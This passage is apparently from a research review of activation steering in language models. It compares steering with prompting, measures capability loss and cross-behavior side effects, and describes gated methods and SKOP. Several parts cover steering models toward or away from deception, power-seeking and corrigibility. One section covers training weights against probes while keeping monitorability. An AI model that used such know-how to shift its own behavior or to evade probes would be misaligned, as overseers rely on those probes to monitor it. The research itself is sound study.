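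The composite also mixes knowledge with bias and safety, so it isn't a pure measure of capability, and an improvement on one score cancels a loss on another. But a narrower measure can hide costs. A-PSR outperforms prompting on the overall score from *AXBENCH*, which counts only concept expression, relevance and fluency. Other benchmarks have different gaps. According to Yang and colleagues, SteeringSafety concentrates on safety behaviors, and FaithSteer-BENCH tests capability at only one setting per method and doesn't cover language quality or safety.

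Yang and colleagues suggest that prompting reduces capability less than steering because it uses the model's existing ability to follow instructions. A prompted model can bring in the concept where it fits in a reply, while a fixed vector shifts the activations at every token in the same way. A prompted model's activations are also more likely to resemble those its later layers received in training.

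The differences between activation methods fit this explanation but don't prove it. Methods that compute a direction from averages or take one from a pretrained dictionary of features generally had worse trade-offs than methods trained on the text they were supposed to produce. A-PSR was designed to mimic the effect of a prompt, and it varies the steering strength from token to token.

The choice of layer may have put some methods at a disadvantage. All the single-layer methods act at layer 20, which is 77% of the way through the smaller model, while the best layers Raj found were between 35% and 70% of the way through. But layer 20 is 48% of the way through the larger model, within that range, and no method beat prompting there either.

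The task also suits prompting, since it is easy to ask a model to mention something. *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts* (Bas and Novak, 2025) tested 50 more varied behaviors on Llama 3.1 8B, with a judge scoring the results from 0 to 100. For personality traits, steering scored 90.8 and prompting 87.9. For misaligned behaviors such as deception, steering scored 71.3 and prompting 69.4. For imitating public figures, steering scored only 51.4 and prompting 89.1. To sound like Marie Curie, a model needs to draw on facts about her life, which a prompt can call up by naming her. The low score for steering doesn't mean that the model lost those facts.

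### Prompts in other languages

Developers usually build steering vectors from English examples and tune their strength on English prompts. Yang and colleagues kept those strengths fixed, gave the models matching instructions in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish, and compared each result with the unsteered model's result in the same language. The table shows how the smaller model's scores changed on the judge's two-point scales, first in English and then averaged over the other four languages. HyperSteer uses a separate network to generate a vector from a description of the concept.

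| Method | Concept expression gained | Relevance lost | Fluency lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.96 → 1.03 | 0.11 → 0.20 | 0.01 → 0.02 |
| A-PSR | 1.31 → 1.34 | 0.48 → 0.58 | 0.07 → 0.05 |
| HyperSteer | 0.79 → 0.80 | 0.34 → 0.72 | 0.16 → 0.45 |
| Difference in means | 0.31 → 0.31 | 0.27 → 0.61 | 0.26 → 0.58 |

The concept comes through about as strongly in other languages as in English, but the side effects at least double for two of these methods. Of the 13 methods that had a clear overall benefit in English, including prompting and fine-tuning, 11 lost more relevance in the other languages and 9 lost more fluency. On the larger model, 14 of 15 such methods lost more relevance and 10 lost more fluency. A developer who tested only English prompts would conclude that the vector works and underestimate its side effects for people using other languages.

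Bringing an unrelated concept into an answer inevitably makes it less relevant to the question, which is why even prompting loses some relevance. This doesn't obviously explain why the loss grows in other languages while concept expression stays the same. The experiment also graded only the replies. Without a test such as MMLU in Korean or Italian, the results don't show whether factual accuracy also falls more in those languages.

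### Why the measurements disagree

Other studies report anything from a negligible cost to a severe one. Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026), in *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, describe changes in MMLU and TriviaQA as minimal and typically below 5%. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* tested three ways of steering Llama 3.3 70B toward honesty, and one of them lowered MMLU by 16 points. Bas and Novak report that coherence, as graded by a judge, was about half as high with steering as with prompting. These are the main figures, with ranges where a study tried several settings or methods:

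| Study | Model | Measure | Comparison | Steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Llama 2 7B | MMLU | 59.6 (unsteered) | 51.1 to 56.0 |
| Li and colleagues | Llama 2 7B | TriviaQA | 47.0 (unsteered) | 43.3 to 46.3 |
| Li and colleagues | Qwen2.5 14B | MMLU | 78.2 (unsteered) | 75.0 to 78.4 |
| *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* | Llama 3.3 70B | MMLU | 82.2 (unsteered) | 65.8 to 78.9 |
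| Bas and Novak | Llama 3.1 8B | Coherence | about 88 (prompted) | 49.3 |

On Llama 2 7B, all six steered settings lowered the MMLU score, by 3.6 to 8.5 points. On Qwen2.5 7B, one setting raised it by 12.3 points, but steering is unlikely to have taught the model anything. The unsteered model scored only 46.1, well below the 66.6 of the smaller 3B model from the same family, so something other than a lack of knowledge, such as the format of its answers, was probably lowering its score. The gain is therefore weaker evidence that steering preserves knowledge than its size suggests.

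Gemma 7B scored 22.0 on MMLU in every condition, below the 25% expected from guessing, so the test could not detect a loss. TriviaQA scores are also suspiciously stable. In each of the four Qwen models, all six steered settings matched the unsteered score to a tenth of a point. Even a mild disturbance would normally change a few answers, which suggests that the steering barely affected the answers or wasn't active during the test. Li and colleagues describe their edit once as applying to the prompt's tokens and once as applying to the tokens after it, so it is unclear which explanation is right.

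#### Strength

At the opposite extreme, Bas and Novak report a coherence score of 49.3, which they describe as an aggregate across all trials. They tried steering strengths from 1 to 20. As strength increased, the behavior grew stronger, peaked at low to moderate strengths and then faded, while coherence fell steadily toward zero. If the aggregate includes the highest strengths, it reflects the range they tested more than the coherence at a setting anyone would use.

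Steering strengths can't be compared directly across studies because the vectors have different lengths. Raj's ratio of vector length to activation length is more useful, and it may also explain why capability can drop suddenly. As in Palit and colleagues' model of fine-tuning, a long added vector can shrink everything else once the network rescales its activations. If the vector is at right angles to the activation, the original content keeps 98% of its size when the vector is a fifth as long as the activation, but only 45% when it is twice as long.

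The experiments with Llama 3.3 70B show a similar jump in lost accuracy as steering gets stronger. Adding a fixed vector for compassion lowered MMLU accuracy by about 7 points at the strength chosen for use. At higher strengths, accuracy fell below 25%, no better than guessing. Replies also grew from about 360 tokens to about 1,000.

Weak steering sometimes improves a model's performance. Yang and colleagues found small gains on MMLU in the smaller Gemma model, which disappeared or became losses when they reversed the vector. The effect of weak steering therefore depends on its direction as well as its strength.

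#### Layer and tokens

The choice of layer matters too, but there is less evidence about it. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, strong fixed steering toward compassion worked best at layer 29 of 80, and coherence collapsed beyond layer 30. In Qwen3.6 27B, a model from another family, the best layer was halfway through the model. Bas and Novak used layer 15 for all 50 behaviors, which may have made some of them look harder to steer than they are. The MMLU figures for Llama 3.3 70B all come from layers chosen for their effect on behavior, so they don't show how much more knowledge the model would have kept if a different layer had been steered.

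The effect of steering also depends on which tokens are steered. Llama 3.3 70B scored 24 out of 100 for honesty when its system prompt told it to deceive. Applying a fixed steering vector to both the prompt and the reply raised the score to 75, but applying it to the reply alone raised it only to 38. Coherence was almost the same, at 89 and 91 respectively.

A study that steered only generated text could report almost no loss on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, even if long answers got much worse. In MMLU, the model does nearly all of its computation while reading the question and then picks an answer at the first output position, so steering only the tokens after that can't change the choice. All the MMLU losses for Llama 3.3 70B come from steering every token, including those in the question.

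#### What counts as a loss

Multiple-choice tests and free-text grading can each miss damage that the other detects. The honesty method that lowered Llama 3.3 70B's MMLU score by 16 points still produced replies with a coherence score of 87, compared with 95 for the model under an honest system prompt. The judge graded the quality of the writing rather than its accuracy. In Raj's results, benchmark scores were acceptable but the replies were broken and unfinished.

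Finally, the studies use different baselines. The MMLU losses are relative to the same model without steering. Bas and Novak compare steering with prompting, and their coherence figures don't include a model with neither. Methods also differ in how much they change the behavior. One that barely changes it will usually reduce capability very little, so losses are only comparable between methods that change the behavior by similar amounts.

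Yang and colleagues also cite *Mind the Performance Gap*, a 2026 study by Sprejer and colleagues, as evidence of a trade-off between behavior and capability when steering individual features. Of the results above, I would trust the two extremes least: the unchanged TriviaQA scores and the pooled coherence score of 49.

### Methods built to limit the loss

A fixed vector changes every token, including those that need no correction. Gated methods first check each token and change only those that seem to need it. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* introduced two such methods. Both train a linear classifier to separate honest from dishonest replies and measure how far each token's activation lies along the classifier's direction. If this value, ρ, is above the classifier's threshold, m, the token stays as it is. If ρ is below m, one method moves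 it to a fixed target on the honest side. The other moves it by

2α(m − ρ)

With α = 1, this reflects the token to the same distance on the other side of the threshold, and larger values of α push it further. The honesty and compassion scores below are for a model whose system prompt tells it to be dishonest or dismissive.

| Method | Honesty | MMLU with honesty steering | Compassion | MMLU with compassion steering |
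|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 24 | 82.2 | 25 | 82.2 |
| Fixed vector | 75 | about 69 | 78 | about 75 |
| Gate with fixed target | 77 | 65.8 | 75 | 78.3 |
| Gate with reflection | 62 | 78.9 | 71 | 82.1 |

The gate with a fixed target did worse than no gate when steering toward honesty. The paper attributes this to ordinary text, such as MMLU questions, often having activations below the honesty threshold. The classifier had learned to separate honest replies from dishonest ones, and that training doesn't determine which side of the threshold neutral text falls on.

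Misfires damage capability more with a fixed target, because steering moves every token below the threshold all the way to that target. Suppose the threshold is 0, honest replies average 1 with a standard deviation of 0.1, and a neutral token sits at −0.1. The experiment placed its target 36 standard deviations above the honest average, or 4.6 in this example, so the token moves by 4.7. Reflection with the experiment's α of 4 moves it by only 0.8.

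Reflection also changed honesty less, which could explain some of its smaller capability loss. MASK, a separate honesty benchmark, allows a closer comparison. Reflection raised the MASK score from 53.6% to 75.5% and the fixed vector raised it to 77.1%, but MMLU fell about 3 points with reflection and about 13 with the fixed vector. This is good evidence that gating can help, though only for one behavior in one model. On Qwen3.6 27B, even the fixed-target gate preserved capability under honesty steering. Developers can check for unwanted steering in advance by running ordinary text through the model and counting how often the gate opens.

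The fixed-target gate and reflection also limited repetition in long conversations. Over ten turns with a distressed user, the share of four-word sequences repeated within a reply rose from about 4% to 18% with the fixed vector. It rose less with the fixed-target gate and stayed stable with reflection.

Activation capping, a milder version of these methods, stops the component along a direction from crossing a limit and leaves activations within the limit unchanged. Setting α to 0.5 in the reflection formula has this effect because it moves each token below the threshold exactly onto it. The change is an eighth as large as with α = 4, so both the loss of capability and the effect on behavior should be smaller. The experiments didn't test this, since they only used values of 1 and above.

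Gating doesn't always keep side effects small. A-PSR adjusts the steering strength for each token, but its composite side effect was still 0.11 to 0.12. Raj cites a newer method, GAPS, that gates individual dimensions of the activation and reportedly achieves a better trade-off between behavior and capability.

Using more examples to build the steering vector may also help. Bas and Novak found that about 10 contrasting examples were enough to find a direction, but that vectors built from 100 or more could be applied more strongly before coherence collapsed. Averaging over more examples removes more of the accidental differences between them, so less of the steering goes in irrelevant directions.

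Preventive steering edits the model's activations only during training. Developers add the vector for an unwanted trait while they fine-tune the model, which weakens the training signal that would shift the weights toward that trait. They remove the vector afterward, so any remaining loss of capability would have to come from the new weights.

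## Why does steering one behavior change others, and can this be predicted?

Steering one behavior can unintentionally change others. For example, a vector that makes a model more thorough may also make it admit uncertainty more often. Such side effects are common and have several plausible causes. Researchers can partly predict whether steering will strengthen or weaken another behavior, but they are worse at predicting by how much.

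### How common are side effects?

*Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (Ong, Sim and colleagues, 2026) measured side effects among 67 behaviors in Gemma-3-4B, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-7B. The behaviors include asking clarifying questions, adding security checks to code and refusing borderline requests. Ong and colleagues built a difference-in-means vector for each behavior from about 50 pairs of prompts, and kept the vectors that reliably changed the behavior they were built for. This left 52 vectors in each Gemma model and 47 in Qwen.

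They applied each vector at one layer near the middle of the model, at five strengths, on 96 prompts covering situations such as coding and emotional support. Another language model rated every reply on all 67 behaviors, mostly on a scale from 1 to 4. For each pair of behaviors, they steered toward one and fitted a straight line to the ratings of the other against steering strength. Each entry in the resulting cross-effect matrix is the fitted change over the full range of strengths. They limited each range to strengths at which the text stayed fluent, so garbled replies can't explain the results.

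Between 33% and 50% of the pairs had a statistically significant effect, with a median size of 0.20 to 0.25 points. The largest effect in Gemma-3-4B was 1.09 points, where steering the model toward clear explanations of policies made it offer more unsolicited suggestions. In a small check, steering in random directions changed the ratings by only about 0.007 points, even at 7.5 times the usual strength.

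A single pattern accounts for about 64% of the variance in each matrix. Some vectors make replies more elaborate, which raises initiative, the use of examples and step-by-step teaching together, while others make replies terser and lower all three. Most of this pattern seems to come from steering rather than from the judge giving long replies higher ratings on many behaviors. Reply length explains at most 19% of the variance in the effects, and the largest pattern in the ratings of unsteered text accounts for no more than 10%.

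Checking whether replies have become longer isn't enough to detect side effects, because about half of the significant ones remain largely unchanged after removing this pattern. In the Gemma models, the pattern accounts for only about 40% of the effects on four core safety behaviors, measured by squared size. The ratings are less certain because, although a second judge model agreed closely with the first, one person's blind ratings met the study's standard for agreement on only 4 of 15 behaviors.

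### Do the directions overlap?

Superposition offers a simple explanation for side effects. When a model represents more features than it has dimensions, some of their directions must overlap. But the chance overlap between any two directions should be small. In 4,096 dimensions, two random directions typically have a cosine of about ±1/√4096, or ±0.016. A large overlap more likely means that the model encodes the two behaviors in related ways, or that the examples used to build the steering vector mixed them together.

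Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, deliberately created the second problem by choosing examples for ten concepts so that about 90% came from one group of topics. They then computed each concept's steering vector by subtracting the average of all the class means from that concept's mean. These vectors had a cosine of 0.849 with the topic direction and a steering score of 0.306 on *AXBENCH*, versus 0.565 with balanced topics. Removing the topic direction from the vectors raised the score to 0.583.

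Their own method doesn't need topic labels. Like SAVE, it uses the spread of the activations as well as their averages. It keeps the part of the vector in directions where the target concept's activations vary more than other concepts' activations do. It scored 0.543 on the unbalanced examples, so some overlap comes from the data and can be avoided.

Overlap between steering vectors doesn't seem to be the main cause of side effects, because the cosine between two vectors poorly predicts how much each affects the other's behavior. In Ong and colleagues' tests on held-out behaviors, cosine explained 6%, 1% and 19% of the variance in the three models, and the best of several refined versions explained 23%. They also found no positive correlation between a vector's cosine with the refusal direction and its measured effect on refusal, so a developer can't assume that a vector is safe because it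 is nearly perpendicular to that direction.

Cosine does poorly partly because it is symmetric, meaning the cosine of A with B equals the cosine of B with A. Side effects often aren't symmetric. In Gemma-3-4B, steering toward thoroughness makes the model disclose uncertainty more, but steering toward disclosing uncertainty makes it less thorough. Suppose the two effects are +0.4 and −0.2. Any symmetric measure of similarity, however sophisticated, has to give the same forecast for both. The best compromise is +0.1, which is off by 0.3 each time, and any nonzero forecast gets one of the two signs wrong.

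Among pairs with significant effects both ways, 18% to 26% had effects with opposite signs. Further tests confirmed all 39 of these pairs in Gemma-3-4B, 89 of the 90 with enough data in Gemma-3-12B, and 46 of 53 in Qwen. But most two-way effects have matching signs, so asymmetry can't be the only reason cosine explains so little.

### Later layers can redirect the change

A steering vector is added at one layer, and later layers transform it before it affects the text. Steering toward one behavior can therefore change another even when their vectors are perpendicular, with a cosine of zero. Suppose steering toward behavior A adds (1, 0) to the activation, steering toward behavior B adds (0, 1), and the first and second coordinates of a later layer determine how strongly the model expresses A and B, respectively. If the layers in between turn (1, 0) into (1, −0.5) and (0, 1) into (0.3, 1),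 then steering toward A weakens B by 0.5, while steering toward B strengthens A by 0.3.

Ong and colleagues used this idea to forecast side effects without doing any steering. From 1,288 to 2,039 ordinary replies per model, they fitted a linear map W that predicts activations four or five layers after the steered layer. They also trained a linear probe r at the later layer for each behavior. Their forecast of the effect of steering A on behavior B is proportional to

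r_B · (W v_A)

where v_A is the steering vector for A. Because the formula represents A by its steering vector and B by its probe, swapping the two behaviors gives a different forecast.

The forecasts were tested on behaviors whose measured effects had been held out, and the main test included only the 37 to 46 behaviors per model that the probes could detect well. In the 10% of cases with the largest predicted effects, the forecasts got the sign of the effect right 68%, 78% and 71% of the time in the three models, compared with 50% to 58% for always guessing the more common sign.

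However, cosine similarity got the sign right in 66%, 75% and 67% of the cases it flagged, and the differences from the forecast could be due to chance. The forecast was clearly better at ranking a new vector's side effects from most negative to most positive. Its average rank correlation with the measured effects was 0.35 to 0.39, compared with 0.14 to 0.28 for cosine. Measurement noise would limit even a perfect forecast to between 0.83 and 0.91.

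The size of a side effect depends more on which behavior is affected than on which steering vector is used. The affected behavior alone explains 34% to 49% of the variance in size, while the steering vector alone explains 5% to 15%. A list of behaviors that usually changed a lot in earlier steering experiments identifies the largest effects better than the forecast does. The forecast flagged a tenth of cases, which included only about a fifth of the largest effects. Developers could use the forecast to decide what to test first, but it is not accurate enough to replace testing.

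Some evidence suggests that the map W improves the forecast, as expected if later layers redirect the change. Comparing the steering vector directly with the probe, without W, lowers the rank correlation from 0.35 to 0.29 in Gemma-3-4B, from 0.39 to 0.34 in Gemma-3-12B, and from 0.35 to 0.25 in Qwen. But when the test includes all 67 behaviors, the version without W does slightly better in Gemma-3-12B. The map also comes from ordinary text, so it captures how activations at two layers vary together, and an added vector may not pass through the layers in the same way.

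### Activations outside the usual range

Another possible explanation is Braun's hypothesis that steering moves activations outside the range the later layers were trained on. *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (2026) proves that an activation shifted by a random steering vector has zero probability of exactly matching an activation that a real prompt produces. This result holds however small the shift is, so it doesn't show that the shift does harm.

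Comparing different steering paths gives better evidence. If the activations for a set of related inputs lie along a curve, a straight line between two of them leaves the curve. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) compared these paths on questions such as which day comes four days after Monday. Steering along a curved surface fitted to the activations produced outputs more like the model's normal ones than steering in a straight line did. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) reports a similar result for steering next-token predictions toward a target distribution. These are simple tasks with an obvious structure, and representations of honesty or refusal may not have such a simple shape.

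Strong steering makes it harder to keep activations within their usual range. In *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations* (2026), the steering vector often had to be about as long as the activation or longer. The paper uses a diffusion model to move steered activations back toward the usual range. *Why Steering Works* (2026) assumes, rather than shows, that capability falls steadily with distance from that range.

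Out-of-range activations are a plausible cause of garbled text and lost capability, but a less convincing explanation for the side effects in the cross-effect matrix, because those occurred in fluent text. Steering in random directions should also push activations out of range, yet it barely changed the ratings.

### How steering can misdirect attention

Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026), in *Don't Lose Focus*, propose a more specific cause of lost capability. Each attention module contains several heads, and in each head every token has three vectors: a query, a key and a value. To decide how much token i should draw on token j, the head compares the query of i with the key of j:

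s_ij = q_i · k_j / √d

where d is the length of these vectors. A softmax function turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, and the head outputs the weighted average of the values.

Query steering adds a vector λr to every query, where r is the difference-in-means vector for the queries. This adds λ r · k_j / √d to each score. If the addition were the same for every token j, the weights wouldn't change, because the softmax depends only on differences between scores. What matters is therefore the change in the gap between two tokens, j and m:

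λ r · (k_j − k_m) / √d

Suppose the token that contains a price has an attention score of 4 and nine less relevant tokens each have a score of 0. The price token gets 86% of the attention. If steering reduces the gap from 4 to 2, the price token gets only 45%.

In Llama 3.1 8B, an attention head typically gives 80% of its attention to fewer than 30 tokens in a prompt of about 250. Luo and colleagues call these the focus tokens and the others the tail. They steered the model with a power-seeking vector while it worked on ordinary tasks, and recorded how attention changed in each head at each step. In 31% of these measurements, at least 10% of the head's attention moved from the focus tokens to the tail.

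The same kind of steering made the model overlook facts in GSM8K problems. One problem states that a pizza delivery costs $15, but the steered model answered that the cost of the pizza was not provided. It made this kind of mistake in 11 of 100 problems. Its accuracy fell by 22 points, from 75% to 53%, so these mistakes could account for at most half of the drop.

#### Removing the harmful part of the vector

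Query steering affects the model only through attention, so preventing all changes in attention would stop the steering from working. When Luo and colleagues removed the directions that account for just 20% of the variation in the keys, steering lost most of its effect on behavior. They therefore developed Steering via Key-Orthogonal Projections (SKOP), which is designed to prevent only the shift in attention from focus tokens to tail tokens.

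SKOP first runs the unsteered model on 4,000 ordinary examples and finds the focus and tail tokens for each head. It then computes S, the average of

(k_a − k_b)(k_a − k_b)ᵀ

over pairs of a focus token a and a tail token b. The expected squared change in the score gap is λ² rᵀSr / d. A few directions usually account for most of S, so removing them from r prevents most of the change. If the columns of U are the main directions, which together account for 90% of S, the new steering vector is

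r′ = r − UUᵀr

SKOP makes this change only in the 20% of heads where r disturbs the gap most relative to its length. The other heads use the original vector. SKOP deletes no information from the model because it projects the steering vector, whereas concept erasure projects the activations.

The table shows results for Llama 3.1 8B. SADI, another steering method, adapts the edit to each input. The last column averages scores on GSM8K, ARC-Challenge, HellaSwag and IFBench, which tests how well a model follows precise instructions.

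| Method | Corrigibility (1 to 4) | TruthfulQA | GSM8K | Average capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 1.94 | 46.1 | 75.2 | 59.6 |
| CAA | 2.79 | 76.8 | 14.0 | 20.3 |
| SADI | 2.49 | 75.9 | 58.6 | 45.4 |
| Query steering | 3.22 | 66.1 | 22.5 | 26.6 |
| SKOP | 3.19 | 65.9 | 66.6 | 55.5 |

SKOP changed behavior almost as much as ordinary query steering, but lowered average capability by about 4 points instead of 33. On a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model, the drop was 7 points instead of 32. The losses without SKOP are much larger than those Raj reported, probably because Luo and colleagues steered every layer and chose each steering strength for its effect on behavior, without limiting the loss of capability. SKOP's advantage might be smaller with gentler steering.

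Luo and colleagues also tested whether the removed part of the vector causes the damage. They steered only the heads that SKOP modifies, using either the whole vector or one of its two parts, and measured capability as the average of HellaSwag and GSM8K scores.

| Part of the vector used | Change in TruthfulQA | Change in capability |
|---|---|---|
| Whole vector | +8.4 | −29.1 |
| Part that SKOP keeps | +7.4 | −6.0 |
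| Part that SKOP removes | +1.7 | −18.4 |
| Removed part, scaled to the length of the kept part | +6.2 | −44.7 |

Another control used shorter versions of the original vectors in these heads, matching the length of SKOP's. The TruthfulQA score was almost the same as with SKOP (64.5 against 64.1), but capability was much lower (36.4 against 62.6). This is good evidence that the damage depends on the vector's direction as well as its length.

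Long prompts should make the problem worse because they contain more irrelevant tokens to attract attention. In a test that required finding a fact in a long text, accuracy with ordinary query steering fell from 99.5% at 1,000 tokens to 72.6% at 16,000. It fell from 99.8% to 88.2% with SKOP, and from 100% to 97.8% without steering.

Luo and colleagues didn't test SKOP on residual-stream steering, which is more common and changes queries, keys, values and MLP outputs together. They prove that part of the analysis still applies. Adding the same vector to every token's input to an attention module changes the keys in a way that raises or lowers all of a token's scores equally, so this change cancels out. The change in the queries still redirects attention exactly as described above. But the values change too, and the proof doesn't cover what happens in later layers.

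### Different vectors can have the same effect

SKOP's vectors differ from the originals but change behavior by almost the same amount. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, argue that steering vectors are never unique in this sense. For weak steering, the change in the model's output scores is approximately αJv, where the matrix J describes how each output score responds to each coordinate of the activation. If a direction n satisfies Jn = 0, then

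J(v + n) = Jv

so v and v + n have the same effect, as do infinitely many other vectors.

The argument is sound if a single such direction n works for every prompt. Venkatesh and Kurapath infer that many such directions exist because activations vary substantially in only a small fraction of their dimensions, though they acknowledge that they haven't verified the connection. Pushing activations along a direction in which they rarely vary could still affect the output.

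Their experiments test a looser kind of equivalence. They added a random perpendicular vector to steering vectors for five traits, including formality and truthfulness, in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 3B. This changed trait scores by an average of only 0.12 standard deviations in Llama and 0.13 in Qwen. They also compared difference-in-means vectors with vectors along the direction of greatest variance. For sentiment in Llama, the two vectors had a cosine similarity of −0.54, but their scores differed by only 0.19 standard deviations. The second result is less convincing than it looks, because two vectors that each had little effect would also produce similar scores.

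Adding a random vector changed the next-token scores 85% to 105% as much as the steering vector did in Qwen, and 54% to 84% as much in Llama. The trait classifiers mostly did not detect these changes. Two vectors that make a model equally formal may therefore have different side effects, so it makes sense to choose between them by testing their effects on other behaviors and abilities.

The central subspace, by contrast, is unique whenever it exists. It depends on the joint distribution of activations and labels, which determines exactly what information in the activations is needed to predict the attribute, but not how the model will respond when someone changes an activation.

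### Reading a behavior is different from controlling it

A direction can detect a behavior accurately and still make the model show less of that behavior when added to its activations. Torop, Masoomi and Dy (2026), in *Inverted Detection and Control in Steering Vectors*, found examples of this in Gemma 3 12B, Qwen 2.5 14B and Olmo 3 7B. They built difference-in-means vectors for the outputs of individual attention heads and steered one head at a time. One vector in Qwen detected wealth-seeking answers with an AUROC of 0.97, but adding it to the head's output made the model choose such answers less often, and subtracting it had the opposite effect.

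The effect held on new questions for 45 inverted vectors, three for each of five concepts in each of three models. These vectors were chosen because they were the strongest cases, so the experiment shows that inverted vectors exist but not how common they are.

The effect on later heads helps to identify inverted vectors. For example, adding an ordinary honesty vector to one head usually makes later heads register more honesty, while adding an inverted one makes them register less. Torop and colleagues measured this effect at the last token of a question, before the model generated any text, and used it to correctly classify 82% of the 90 vectors they had selected, half of which were inverted. They don't claim to know why the inversion happens.

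They then applied the test to inference-time intervention (ITI), a method that steers the attention heads that best detect a concept. Reversing the vectors the test marked as inverted improved control in 27 of 30 experiments, by 0.9% to 138%. Inverted vectors are therefore common enough to weaken a standard steering method. The study measured only control of the chosen behavior, so it doesn't show whether reversing these vectors also reduces side effects.

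Ong and colleagues found a similar gap when predicting side effects. Even with the actual change in Gemma-3-4B's activations under steering, their probes' predictions had a rank correlation of only 0.33 with the measured effects. These probes had learned to recognize behaviors in ordinary text. Directions fitted to predict how behavior changes under steering reached 0.65 on vectors not used in the fitting.

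## Does training the weights around one attribute cost other knowledge?

A change to the weights can't be switched off the way a steering vector can, and the damage it does depends heavily on what the training loss rewards. A loss that rewards only telling two classes apart doesn't reward preserving the differences within each class, and most of what a model knows consists of such differences. Developers usually add terms to the loss to protect the rest of the model. With these terms, scores on general benchmarks have mostly fallen only slightly, although one method cut a model's score on grade-school arithmetic by a third. Refusals of harmless requests have often risen more than benchmark scores have fallen.

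### Why separating two classes could erase the rest

The clearest example comes from image classification. In *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020) studied networks that kept training after they had classified every training image correctly. In the last layer, the activations for each class gathered around their average until the variation within the class was negligible. The paper calls this neural collapse. *On the Role of Neural Collapse in Transfer Learning* (2021) describes it as the variance within classes shrinking toward zero relative to the distance between the class means.

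Recording the breed doesn't help a network that only has to tell cats from dogs. The classification loss depends on the activation only through the class scores, so variation that doesn't affect the scores doesn't affect the loss. Any general pressure to keep weights small can then remove that variation without raising the loss.

In the earlier two-coordinate example, full collapse would move every honest activation to (1, 0) and every dishonest one to (−1, 0), which would erase the sign of x2 and the information it carries about the capital. If partial collapse only shrinks x2 to a hundredth of its size, a refitted probe may still read its sign, but a later layer with fixed weights receives a signal from x2 that is a hundred times weaker.

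Language models differ from these classifiers in ways that should weaken the effect. Papyan, Han and Donoho studied the last layer of networks trained only to classify. Safety training often lasts only tens or hundreds of steps, acts on middle layers, and starts from a model that learned to predict text. Even in image classifiers, the collapse may not extend beyond the training data. *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022) gives an example where it does not appear on test images.

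Greater class separation can make features less useful for other tasks even without full collapse. In *Why Do Better Loss Functions Lead to Less Transferable Features?*, Kornblith and colleagues (2020) compared image classifiers trained with different loss functions and found this pattern. *Quantifying the Variability Collapse of Neural Networks* (2023) cites related evidence that lowering a temperature setting in the training loss reduces separation and improves transfer.

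Contrastive learning has a similar problem called feature suppression. It trains a network to place two altered copies of the same image close together and different images far apart. If color is enough to match the copies, the network may never learn to represent shape. In *Fisher Contrastive Learning to Mitigate Feature Suppression*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) count a feature from a chosen list as suppressed if no linear function of the representation predicts it perfectly, so a suppressed feature may still be present in a nonlinear form.

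#### The link to the central subspace

Contrastive training can find the same subspace as sufficient dimension reduction. *Understanding Contrastive Learning via Gaussian Mixture Models* (Bansal, Kavis and Sanghavi, 2024) shows that, for Gaussian classes with a shared covariance, a standard contrastive loss finds the smallest linear projection that preserves the probability of each class. The training data are unlabeled pairs of points that tend to come from the same class. With two classes and centered data, the projection is onto the single direction β that SIR returns. In the two-coordinate example, the projection gives u, which contains no information about the capital.

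Tian, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *MDDO*, reach a similar result for contrastive learning with labels, using a formula instead of gradient training. Take two independent examples, with centered activations X and X′ and labels Y and Y′, and compute

M = −E[ X X′ᵀ · |Y − Y′| ]

With a yes/no label, pairs that share a label contribute nothing, and pairs with different labels have a weight of 1. If p is the share of positive examples and δ the difference between the class means, the formula simplifies to

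M = 2p²(1 − p)² δδᵀ

The only direction left is δ, and multiplying it by the inverse covariance matrix gives β again. Tian and colleagues prove the general version under the same linearity and coverage conditions that SIR requires.

The two results show that a purely contrastive loss on a yes/no label does not reward keeping more than one direction, so if other information survives, something other than that loss must preserve it. Both results concern linear maps onto a few dimensions, so they don't show that training a language model would reach this solution.

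### What keeps other knowledge in place

One such reason is that many of these methods train only a low-rank adapter, or LoRA. The original weight matrix W stays fixed, and training learns a correction:

W′ = W + BA

Here A maps the input down to a few dimensions and B maps the result back up. Libon and colleagues (2026) use 64 dimensions in *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability*. For a 4,096-dimensional input, the correction is therefore zero on a subspace of at least 4,032 dimensions. This makes broad damage less likely but doesn't rule it out, because Libon and colleagues adapt the attention and MLP matrices in every layer, and the erasure experiments showed that removing a single badly chosen direction can ruin performance on some tasks.

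A second safeguard penalizes changes in the model's output. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the original model's next-token probabilities and the new model's:

KL = Σ p_original · log(p_original / p_new)

If the original model gives "Canberra" a probability of 90% and a single alternative 10%, lowering "Canberra" to 85% produces a penalty of 0.011. Lowering it to 60% produces a penalty of 0.226, about twenty times as much. The activations can change without adding to the penalty as long as the output probabilities stay the same. But Libon and colleagues compute the penalty on 16 exchanges per step from a pool of 1,000, so a fact that never comes up in that pool is protected only indirectly, through weights it shares with facts that do.

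Developers can also preserve the activations themselves on a set of retained text. Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, penalize the distance between the old and new activations on ordinary conversations. This is stricter than a KL penalty, but its protection also depends on what the text covers. The unlearning method RMU uses a similar penalty and still caused large losses on topics close to the erased one.

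Finally, the loss can stop pushing once it has achieved enough. Suppose z is a probe's score for a token, with positive values indicating harm. Libon and colleagues use the hinge loss

max(0, 1 + z)

which is zero once z reaches −1. Cross-entropy would keep pushing, though more and more weakly: its gradient is 27% of the maximum at z = −1 and 0.7% at z = −5. When they tried both on Mistral 7B, the trade-off between harmfulness and general ability was almost the same, presumably because the remaining push was too weak to matter over 50 steps.

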